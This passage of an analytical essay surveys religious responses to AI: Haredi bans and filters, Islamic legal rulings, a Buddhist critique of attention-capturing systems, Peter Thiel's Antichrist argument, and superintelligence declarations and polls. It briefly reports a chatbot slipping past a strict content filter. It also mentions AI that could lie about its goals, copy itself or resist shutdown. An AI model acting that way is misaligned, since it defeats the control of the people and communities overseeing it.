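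Filters do not work well either. Spiriton describes a test in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel, on a computer with the strictest Haredi filter. Within minutes, the chatbot was discussing theologies without a God and encouraging a supposed yeshiva student to join the army. A Haredi man told Spiriton that several of his friends had removed their stricter filters because they made AI useless for work. Rules that are too strict can therefore protect people less than milder ones.

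In May 2026, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of the Satmar Hasidim, admitted that AI was harder to keep out than computers or smartphones had been. Families could once refuse to bring a device home, he said, but "this time there is no such solution." Israel National News reports that he ordered his followers to tell their institutions about anyone they knew who used AI. The order may deter some people from using AI, but it also gives users a reason to hide it.

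The rabbis are right that AI can draw people away from their communities. Malki, a 21-year-old who left a Hasidic community in Israel, told Spiriton she couldn't imagine having left without AI. She had grown up believing that outsiders were monstrous and did not dare contact the organisations that help people leave, but she could ask a chatbot about work, love and how to tell her parents. The rabbis would count her as a victim of AI, while she thinks it helped her begin her real life. They disagree about whether her old life was good for her, which more evidence about chatbots would not resolve.

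Haredi Jews may end up compromising on AI, as they did on the internet. In 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to oppose the internet. Keene reports that their leaders first wanted a total ban but settled for filters, and online business now supports many Haredi families.

### Orthodox Jews who welcome AI

Other Orthodox Jews object to the bans. Mosaic's *Why a Group of Rabbis Banned ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the historian Jacob J. Schacter, who argues that "It is how technology is used that matters" and offers the printing press as a precedent. Student's *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (2026) similarly argues that AI is a tool and compares it to iron. These comparisons are a good answer to the fear of forbidden information, since books can spread heresy too. They are a weaker answer to the Gur decree, because people can confide in AI and expect it to reply, which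 they don't do with a printing press or iron.

Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach to less observant Jews, has embraced AI. According to NEWSru.co.il, its representatives suggested to the computer scientist Moshe Koppel that he build Rav Dicta, a chatbot that answers questions from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is mainly for learning and should not replace a rabbi. Israel National News' *New AI platform brings Jewish tradition into the digital age* (2026) describes a platform with ties to Chabad that began using AI in August 2026 to explain Jewish law and connect people with more than 1,000 rabbis. Chabad's position makes sense for people who live far from any rabbi. In Lakewood, where rabbis are plentiful, a chatbot offers less and could weaken existing ties.

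Even enthusiastic users usually deny that AI can issue rulings on Jewish law. Rabbi Aharon Harel uses it almost every day but warns against treating it as a legal authority, according to *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026). A rabbinic answer on Yeshiva.co grants that machines might one day surpass people at remembering, analysing and applying the law, but distinguishes information about the law from a ruling.

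### What Muslim jurists permit

Muslim jurists have been more welcoming. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which its council adopted in Doha that May, it ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

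- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult religions or their symbols.
- It must protect information, rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
- People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

These conditions can conflict. A government may say that using AI to recognise faces in the street protects national security, while the people it watches may say it violates their rights. The Academy did not say which condition should prevail or who should check that developers meet them.

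In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) describe a method that jurists could use, the "jurisprudence of balancing". Jurists first ask whether Islamic law clearly forbids an action. If it does, they do no balancing. Otherwise they find out what the technology really does, decide whether an existing legal category fits it, and weigh its benefits and harms, following an old legal maxim that "preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits".

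Taken literally, the maxim would forbid almost every medical technology. If a diagnostic system saved 30 lives a year but its errors killed two people, a hospital that refused to cause any harm would have to let the 30 die. But AbuTaleb and colleagues also cite the Qur'an's judgement that wine and gambling have some benefit, but that "their sin is greater than their benefit". This verse weighs harm against benefit. The two principles are consistent if the maxim decides only close cases, or those where the possible harm is very large. Extinction is clearly a large enough harm, but jurists would still have to decide how likely it must be before they forbid the research.

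### Trusteeship and the right to refuse

AbuTaleb and colleagues see the danger more in powerful people who forget that their power is a trust from God than in the machine itself. They quote the Prophet Muhammad's saying, "Every one of you is a shepherd and is responsible for his flock." On this view, an executive whose product shapes the thinking of billions must answer to God for them, even if no court holds the company liable. People stand to lose their faith, intellect, dignity and privacy, among other things.

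Developers would also have to answer for harm in this life. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare them to doctors, whom the Islamic tradition held liable for foreseeable harm. AI complicates this rule because engineers cannot foresee everything a trained model will do. Still, a doctor who gives patients a drug whose effects nobody understands is at fault for giving it, and a court could treat a company that released an unpredictable model the same way. God's judgement covers harms that courts miss, but the thought of it can restrain only developers who believe in it.

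The Academy recommended studying whether AI should have legal personality. If the law made an AI system responsible for its own actions, its makers might escape blame, which would defeat the purpose of trusteeship.

AbuTaleb and colleagues warn people without specialist training not to use the balancing method to reach rulings on their own, and suggest that AI systems refer personal religious questions to a qualified human scholar. They think Muslim scholars judged social media too late, after people had formed habits that were hard to change, and want scholars to help shape AI's purpose and design from the start.

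Some Muslims think such guidance concedes too much. In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024), a visiting scholar at Cambridge, objects that people who ask how to live well with AI tacitly accept its arrival as inevitable. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes to support a tyrant. He also recalls the Qur'an's story of the golden calf, in which al-Samiri persuades people to melt down their valuables and worship the result because it makes a lowing sound. Chaudhary thinks companies are likewise melting down human culture to make language models, which some people now revere.

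The comparison with sorcery fits AI's appearance of life better than its abilities. The snakes of Pharaoh's sorcerers did nothing useful, but AI systems can prove theorems, whether or not anything in them is alive.

Chaudhary wants people and communities to keep the option of refusing AI "without any disadvantage". This would be hard to guarantee. A government could require banks and hospitals to keep human staff for people who want them, but it could hardly compensate people for every job that goes to a faster worker who uses AI. Communities and individuals may also want different things. For example, a town might reject an AI system that a patient there needs.

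Muslim governments have mostly chosen to shape AI rather than refuse it. In March 2025, 53 member countries of ICESCO, an intergovernmental body for education, science and culture, approved the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (ICESCO and SDAIA, 2026). One of the charter's sponsors, the Saudi government's AI authority (SDAIA), also promotes the technology.

### Hershock on craving

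The Buddhist philosopher Peter Hershock, of the East-West Center in Honolulu, argues in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (Hershock, 2020) that people could be in danger even if AI gave them exactly what they wanted.

He starts from the Buddhist teaching that all things arise in dependence on one another. He explains karma as the way people's values, intentions and actions shape what they later experience. People who keep acting on desire get better at wanting, and to keep wanting they must keep feeling that something is missing, so they become less satisfied as they get more of what they want.

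AI speeds up this spiral. Companies learn from every click what holds a person's attention, and their software uses the information to offer something more attractive, which produces more clicks. Hershock calls these systems "karmic engines". They strengthen cravings without forcing anyone to do anything, until people can no longer easily tell a choice from a compulsion. People lose control of their attention, and with it the ability to change what they care about.

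The spiral depends on how quickly expectations rise. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the difference between how good a video is and how good they expected it to be. If better recommendations raise quality from 6 to 8 and expectations from 5 to 8, satisfaction falls from 1 to 0. If expectations rise only to 6, satisfaction rises to 2. The Facebook users who became slightly happier after a month away give Hershock some support, but many wants end once people satisfy them. For example, people usually stop wanting help with a tax form once an AI agent has filled it in.

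The argument is therefore stronger against companies that sell advertising or companionship than against those that charge for finished work. Hershock's separate worry about finished work is that people who leave remembering, research and even parenting to "smart services" will stop using their own intelligence.

In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) distinguishes the alignment "problem", which engineers might solve, from an alignment "predicament". The predicament is that people's values conflict, and a system that serves them faithfully will amplify the conflicts. Leo XIV objected to a few companies choosing AI's values for everyone, but Hershock argues that letting everyone choose would not be enough, because their choices would still express craving.

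This is also why regulation alone cannot remove the danger. A company could protect its users' data, explain its software and compensate people for its mistakes, and still give each user an endless supply of whatever is hardest to resist. Hershock thinks people can change course, since karma is neither fate nor chance. He recommends training attention through Buddhist practice, which he likens to a vaccine. Unlike a vaccine, though, this training takes years of daily effort, and companies can test new ways of capturing attention on millions of people at once.

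Hershock asks for more than individual effort. He wants designers to favour concentration over distraction, and his book *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) has chapters on data governance and education. He does not recommend withdrawal, and in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#7 Peter Hershock* he discusses problems with "digital asceticism" as well as digital hedonism. A Gur Hasid who obeys the ban on chatbots might avoid their temptations without learning to govern his attention.

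Buddhists also have reasons to welcome AI, because they are committed to ending the suffering of all sentient beings. Hershock himself can easily imagine AI helping to end hunger and give everyone access to health care. A hungry person needs food, which is different from a craving that meditation should cure. Buddhists who take this seriously might accept some distraction in rich countries if AI also made medicine cheaper in poor ones, though a government could try to get the medicine without the distraction.

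Hershock's priorities are also open to question. In 2020 he called superintelligence "a long distant worry" and expected AI to transform human experience well before superintelligence arrived. METR's measurements make that order less certain. *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, a Buddhist essay that builds on his work, treats the predicament as something to address "in addition to solving AI safety problems". This is a safer position, because people can train their attention only if AI does not kill them.

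## Peter Thiel's Christian argument against those who would stop AI

The investor Peter Thiel uses Christian prophecy to warn people about critics of AI, while most religious critics use their traditions to warn about the technology itself. He thinks that fear of catastrophe, including fear of AI, could persuade people to accept a world government, which could bring the Antichrist to power. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is the final deceiver, who sets himself in Christ's place before the end of the world.

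Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. He is a Protestant and traces his faith to René Girard, a Catholic thinker who taught him at Stanford.

### What Thiel has published and what others report

In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) described them in advance as off the record, but several news organisations obtained recordings or transcripts. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’*, published in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter critical of Thiel, reports that its author checked the transcripts against the audio. The press quotations are therefore probably accurate, but Thiel has not published the lectures,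 so readers often cannot see the quotations in context.

Thiel's published words are a more reliable guide to his views. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, in which Thiel called "one-world governance" the "default political solution" to existential risks. He added that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking about Armageddon "nonstop". In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, d'Ancona quotes him asking people who discuss existential risks to also discuss the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state". Thiel has also written two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative American religious journal.

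Thiel's harshest remarks about particular people come mainly from his closed lectures. According to The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025), he called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that Thiel thinks such people, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, are helping to build institutions that a later ruler could use, but does not think they serve evil knowingly.

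Thiel took the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026. In Nashville he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting AI's unpopularity, according to recordings obtained by Politico and cited in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026). He never said who the Antichrist was, and Motycka complains in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that he still had not after about six hours. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, the second half of an earlier interview, Thiel says that people can think of the Antichrist as a type, a system or a person. If the Antichrist can be a system, a treaty could help create it even if all its signatories had good intentions.

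### From fear to world government

According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, Thiel likes two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world, but thinks they share a "plot hole" because neither explains how the Antichrist takes over. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic Christian account, reports Thiel's explanation that people who are frightened enough of nuclear weapons or AI will give up their freedom to someone who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

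First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World*, the first of Thiel and Wolfe's essays, illustrates this with the comic *Watchmen*. A billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions in New York, and the frightened Americans and Soviets form a world government. The essay also uses a real example, the 1946 film *One World or None*, which presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life and death. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, agreed that lasting peace required a world government. Thiel and Wolfe rename the choice between one world and none "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and think a Christian should answer "Neither".

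Their case against a halt to AI depends on four claims:

- Fear of a catastrophe makes people willing to accept worldwide control of a technology.
- Worldwide control requires a world government or leads to one.
- A world government would probably become a tyranny.
- This tyranny is at least as great a danger as the technology.

The claim about tyranny is plausible. About three million people fled East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up, but nobody could flee a government that ruled everywhere. A world federation might begin with elections and courts, but if those failed, people would find it very hard to restore them. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since a tyranny that lasted forever would itself be an existential catastrophe.

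### Whether a treaty requires a world state

The history of nuclear weapons counts against the first two claims. In 1946, when fear of the bomb was intense, the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Eighty years later the world has had neither a world government nor a nuclear war between the great powers, so the choice in the film's title was false.

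Thiel and Wolfe write that President Kennedy revived the dream of one world in a speech in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But in that speech Kennedy also announced talks on a nuclear test ban. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, and they remained independent countries and bitter rivals.

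Later agreements went further. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have no army and cannot pass laws, has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

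Neither treaty has worked perfectly. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, but investigators later found that its air force had kept using such weapons. The world survived these failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive one superintelligence. A halt that could not tolerate one violation would need much stronger enforcement than either treaty has, which is where Thiel's objection is strongest. Nick Bostrom, who worries about existential risk, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. He argued that if a technology let almost anyone destroy civilisation, preventing this might require extremely effective surveillance and global governance.

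As long as training a dangerous system takes huge data centres, inspectors could count the chips without reading anyone's messages. If people could train a superintelligence on a few home computers, enforcing a halt would mean watching private citizens everywhere, and Thiel's fear would be much better founded. That possibility is a reason to write limits on inspectors' powers into the treaty and to act while the chips are still easy to find, but it does not rule out a treaty.

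Fear does make governments more powerful, as it did in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But people usually turn to their own government. Covid-19 killed millions of people worldwide, yet the pandemic agreement that countries adopted in 2025 expressly denies the World Health Organization any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

In a 2022 interview, Thiel said people should be "at least as scared of the Antichrist as of Armageddon" (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026, *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*). Even someone who fears both equally has to consider how much a treaty would change each risk. Suppose that without a treaty the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of permanent tyranny is 2%, a total of 12%. If a treaty cut the chance of extinction to 5% but raised the chance of tyranny to 4%, the total would fall to 9% and the treaty would be worth having.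 If it instead raised the chance of tyranny to 8%, the total would be 13% and the treaty would do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, and Thiel does not estimate them.

### Whether stagnation is the greater danger

Thiel also fears what would happen without new technology. He thinks progress outside computing has been slow for decades and blames excessive regulation, bad education and a widespread fear of science. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the premises that the Antichrist will create a stagnant global state while claiming to bring peace and safety, and that AI is the only promising way to avoid stagnation.

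Girard's work suggests why stagnation might be dangerous, and Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) quotes an explanation by the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti. In Girard's theory, people want things because other people want them, so they become rivals. Economic growth can ease some of these rivalries, because without it a person can become richer only at someone else's expense.

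There is some evidence for this. Before industrialisation, incomes hardly rose for centuries at a time, and conquest was one of the few quick ways for a ruler to get richer. The slump of the early 1930s helped bring Hitler to power, although that was a sudden collapse rather than slow growth. Japan is a better test, because its economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s. It is still a peaceful democracy with very little violent crime. So at least a country that is already rich can survive decades of slow growth, though Japan has been able to use technology from countries that grew faster.

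Halting superintelligence also would not end economic growth. People could still develop new medicines and sources of energy, and find new uses for existing AI systems. In the 2022 interview, Thiel praised the mRNA vaccines as a breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that only AI can prevent stagnation.

### The same prophecies read against AI

Others see the deceiver in the technology. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Woodhouse contrasts Thiel with Paul Kingsnorth, the Orthodox critic of the Machine. Woodhouse is not religious but wonders whether Kingsnorth is right, because a superintelligence could lie about its goals and people would have to take its word on faith.

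The biblical passages fit both readings.

| Passage | Read against those who would halt AI | Read against AI |
|---|---|---|
| People say "peace and safety" just before destruction comes (1 Thessalonians 5) | Regulators promise safety from AI | Companies promise that AI is safe |
| The "man of sin" presents himself as God (2 Thessalonians 2) | A world ruler claims absolute authority | People treat a machine as a god |
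| The whole earth follows a beast, and nobody can buy or sell without its mark (Revelation 13) | A world state controls all trade | People need one digital system for every payment |

The first passage, which Thiel relies on most, may even fit the opposite reading better. Paul warns people who feel safe when they are in danger, which describes those who dismiss warnings about AI more closely than those who give them.

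According to Thiel and Wolfe's own essay, Christians over the centuries have identified the Antichrist with Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt, which shows how flexible these prophecies are. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, an analysis for Baptist News Global, proposes Thiel because he has enormous wealth, political influence and technology that helps states watch their citizens.

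The essay also suggests that a world ruler would need advanced technology. In Thiel and Wolfe's interpretation of *New Atlantis*, a story by the seventeenth-century philosopher Francis Bacon, the Antichrist secretly runs an island of scientists whose ships and aircraft will let him conquer the world. AI could be much more useful to such a ruler than those ships and aircraft. Woodhouse discusses *AI 2027*, a forecast whose happier ending, in which people keep control of superintelligence, probably still replaces democracy with autocracy. A chief executive or president who controlled the superintelligence could rule the world without any treaty. Thiel's fear of tyranny is therefore also a reason to slow AI development.

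Christians who interpret every verse the same way can still disagree about an AI treaty. To judge whether inspectors or AI companies are more likely to produce a tyrant, they need evidence about institutions and technology, which the Bible doesn't provide.

### Replies from theologians

In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, something holds back the "man of sin" until the appointed time. Theologians call this restrainer by Paul's Greek term, *katechon*, and many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. According to Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, Thiel thinks the United States might be the restrainer today, but could become the Antichrist if it turned into a uniform world order.

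In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow rejects the whole scheme. He argues that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is a false dilemma because in the Bible Armageddon is both the Antichrist's doing and his fate, so a Christian who expects one has to expect the other. He also denies that technology can summon or restrain the Antichrist, and thinks the lust for power needs restraining, in entrepreneurs as much as in governments. He asks why Thiel and Wolfe show so little interest in Jesus.

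Other critics object to how Thiel uses his sources. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that Girard spent his career exposing the violence behind social order, so nobody can use his work to make force and control look holy. Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, published in July 2026, draws heavily on Pope Benedict XVI. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) accuses Thiel of misunderstanding Benedict.

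The second essay also relies on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian. He brings world peace and offers each church what it has always wanted. As Lichtenberg recounts, an Orthodox elder unmasks him by asking what he believes about Christ, a question he cannot answer. The story is a good warning against trusting a leader just because he is kind and promises peace. But the elder's question tests a person's faith, and nobody can use it to tell whether an arms treaty gives inspectors too much power.

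These replies matter most to people who accept the Bible's authority. They do not weaken a secular version of Thiel's argument, because an unaccountable world government would be dangerous even without an Antichrist.

### Thiel's interests and the Marxist reading

Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly matches the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir benefits from light oversight of surveillance, and Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies. These interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't refute them. Financial interests also don't reliably predict what people in the industry say. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him, although all three run AI companies. Thiel himself was once a leading donor to Yudkowsky's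 institute.

The philosophers Giorgio Cesarale and Matteo Pasquinelli look beyond Thiel's investments in a Marxist reading published in June 2026. They argue that he blames moral and scientific decline for a stagnation that capitalism caused, and that his talk of the Antichrist distracts workers and investors from the real causes. They trace his ideas to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis and thought that politics depends on recognising an enemy. Schmitt feared a unified world and looked for powers that could hold it back. Cesarale and Pasquinelli argue that for Thiel the real enemy is China, the only country able to challenge the power of the United States and its control of data.

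Parts of this reading are weak. Cesarale and Pasquinelli see no need to find out what Thiel said in the lectures, because they think his earlier work already reveals it. They say he merges the restrainer with the Antichrist, whereas Lonsdale's account keeps the two apart. They also describe AI as reaching its limits, but METR found in November that AI agents were still improving very quickly. Even if Thiel's theology serves American capitalism, a world government might still be dangerous.

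Their best evidence is an essay that Thiel presented at Stanford in 2004, about a year after he co-founded Palantir. After the attacks of 11 September, he recommended relying less on the United Nations and more on Echelon, a secret system through which intelligence services cooperate, as the path to a "truly global pax Americana". He too had responded to a frightening danger by proposing a form of worldwide control. Citizens would have had less say over it than over a treaty, because a treaty's text is public and their governments can refuse to sign it.

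## Joint campaigns and what surveys show about belief and fear of AI

Thiel warns that fear of AI could unite people behind a single authority, but so far it has led them to sign a few joint declarations. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories disagree about God, capitalism and Donald Trump, so it is a good test of whether people with opposed worldviews can act together. Surveys provide only partial evidence on a separate question, whether a person's worldview predicts how much they fear AI.

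### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists many of the early signatories.

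| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell |
| Religious figures | Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser; Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, evangelical leaders |
| Conservative commentators | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Former officials | Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
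| Business | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson |
| Other public figures | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Prince Harry and Meghan |

Benanti signed seven months before Leo XIV published an encyclical that leaves superintelligence out.

The signatories gave different reasons. Russell said the proposal was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Gordon-Levitt, an actor, complained that AI companies want to "groom our kids" and turn everyone into "slop junkies". If researchers solved alignment, Russell would have what he asked for, but Moore might still object. Gordon-Levitt's complaint is about how companies make money, which alignment would not change.

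### What the wording leaves out

All these people could sign because the statement does not explain where the danger comes from. The first of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition suits people who fear losing control of a machine, and the second suits those who would object even to a safe superintelligence, since they can keep withholding their consent. People who look forward to superintelligence can sign too, because the prohibition could end.

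FLI's own poll found a similar mixture of views. For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% never wanted anyone to develop it and 34% would accept it once someone had shown it to be safe. The majority would therefore break up if scientists ever announced that they had succeeded. (FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

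Max Tegmark, FLI's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because although only 5% supported the present lack of regulation, the other 95% would include people who want stricter rules for the race rather than an end to it.

The statement also leaves out how a prohibition would work. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, set a limit on chips or computing power, or include a plan for a country that refuses to take part. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty and monitoring of chips, but including either measure would probably have lost FLI some signatures. For example, a conservative who distrusts international bodies can support a sentence about safety more easily than inspections by a foreign team.

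The most thorough critics of technology would find it hard to accept the preamble to the superintelligence statement, which begins with the hope that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" (quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 2025). Ellul thought a technology's good uses bring the bad ones with them, and Kingsnorth asks writers not to use AI at all.

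Most resistance came from the technology industry and the American government. Many people in both opposed pauses of this kind because they thought the worries were unwarranted and that a pause would hold back innovation and growth, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). FLI's announcement lists no head of a leading AI company among the signatories. Several of these heads had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but it did not call for them to give up something they were trying to build.

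### The declarations of 2026

In March 2026, more than 40 organisations backed a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). These organisations included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, as well as Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, as did the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader for the first time, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*.

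The declaration includes nearly everybody's reasons for concern, from a trade unionist's to a pastor's, whereas the 2025 statement won broad support by leaving reasons out. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a Stop the Race to Replace Humans campaign page that carries part of the declaration's text, describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. The preamble mentions privacy and national security, as well as childhood, faith and family.

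The declaration repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. It also says that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself without supervision, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These specific rules would be easier to write into law than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can test whether an off-switch works. They would also address some dangers earlier, since a system could copy itself long before it outperformed everyone at everything. But a government could adopt the easier demands, such as honest descriptions of what a product can do, and ignore the prohibition.

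The declaration's supporters do not all fear the same thing. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that these new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

A third declaration was closer to Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI. Some 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates adopted the Rome Declaration on 16 July 2026, after a three-day conference held mostly at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*. It covers nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as AI, and demands that people disarm both arms races "before they define the next century as well" (Adibuah, 2026,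 *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*). Someone could support this without believing that a superintelligence would ever act against its owners, because an arms race is dangerous even when the weapons work as intended.

### What the campaigns had achieved by late 2026

The 2025 statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day, and the count on the Future of Life Institute's website later reached 134,015. But no government had prohibited superintelligence by the end of 2026. The institute had also published a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month halt in AI training, but Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

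FLI had more success with a more immediate danger. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This is much less than a ban, but it shows that a Republican governor will work with an organisation best known for warning about extinction when the subject is protecting families.

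Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and President Trump objected that it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The campaigns may have made it easier for the executives to speak out, but there is no good evidence that they caused the call.

### What Americans think about AI

Ortutay and Sanders were reporting a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. (FLI's 64% figure came from a different question.) About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

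The campaigns can appeal to this large majority, but "human control" can mean several things. One person may be thinking of a superintelligence that escapes its makers, and another of a hospital that lets software turn patients away.

The wording of a question also affects whether Democrats and Republicans appear to disagree about AI. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited when asked in June 2025 about AI "in daily life". The gap may have opened during the 15 months between the polls, or Republicans may dislike AI in their own lives as much as Democrats do but be less willing to slow an American industry. When Pew repeated its question with 3,488 adults in June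 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both, almost the same as a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### Whether religious people fear AI more

Labow's report gives no breakdown by religion, so we have to rely on smaller academic surveys. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. It asked them "How religious would you say you are?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and measured their worry about eight possible results of AI, such as a robot doctor or a job threatened by AI, on another seven-point scale.

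After Palm and colleagues controlled for gender, education, trust in science and other factors, each extra point of religiousness was associated with 0.08 more points of worry. The most religious people were therefore about half a point more worried than the least religious (6 × 0.08 = 0.48). This difference is modest but larger than the 0.27-point difference between women and men. Religiousness made no clear difference to whether people supported the further development of AI or thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Religion's total effect could be larger if it also changes how much people trust science, which the calculation holds constant.

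*God or the Machine?* (2026) also reports more anxiety about AI among more religious people in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and a similar pattern in perceptions of AI as a threat among 411 religious Americans. The researchers suggest that a moral objection to interfering with nature may partly explain these results. That objection resembles Leo's criticism of transhumanism, though people could hold it without having read him.

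The question in these surveys that comes closest to the campaigns' demand is about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can feel. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems, but among AI researchers, the more religious ones were more likely to want governments to encourage them. Religion may affect people who build AI differently, or the religious people who choose that career may be unusual.

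Results from Europe are mixed. Palm and colleagues cite a study in which strongly religious Polish students were more likely to fear AI, while *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence* reports that more religious students in Poland and Britain were more willing to trust it. Both findings could be true of the same students, since a person can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what AI will do to society.

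### Whether believers share their leaders' worries

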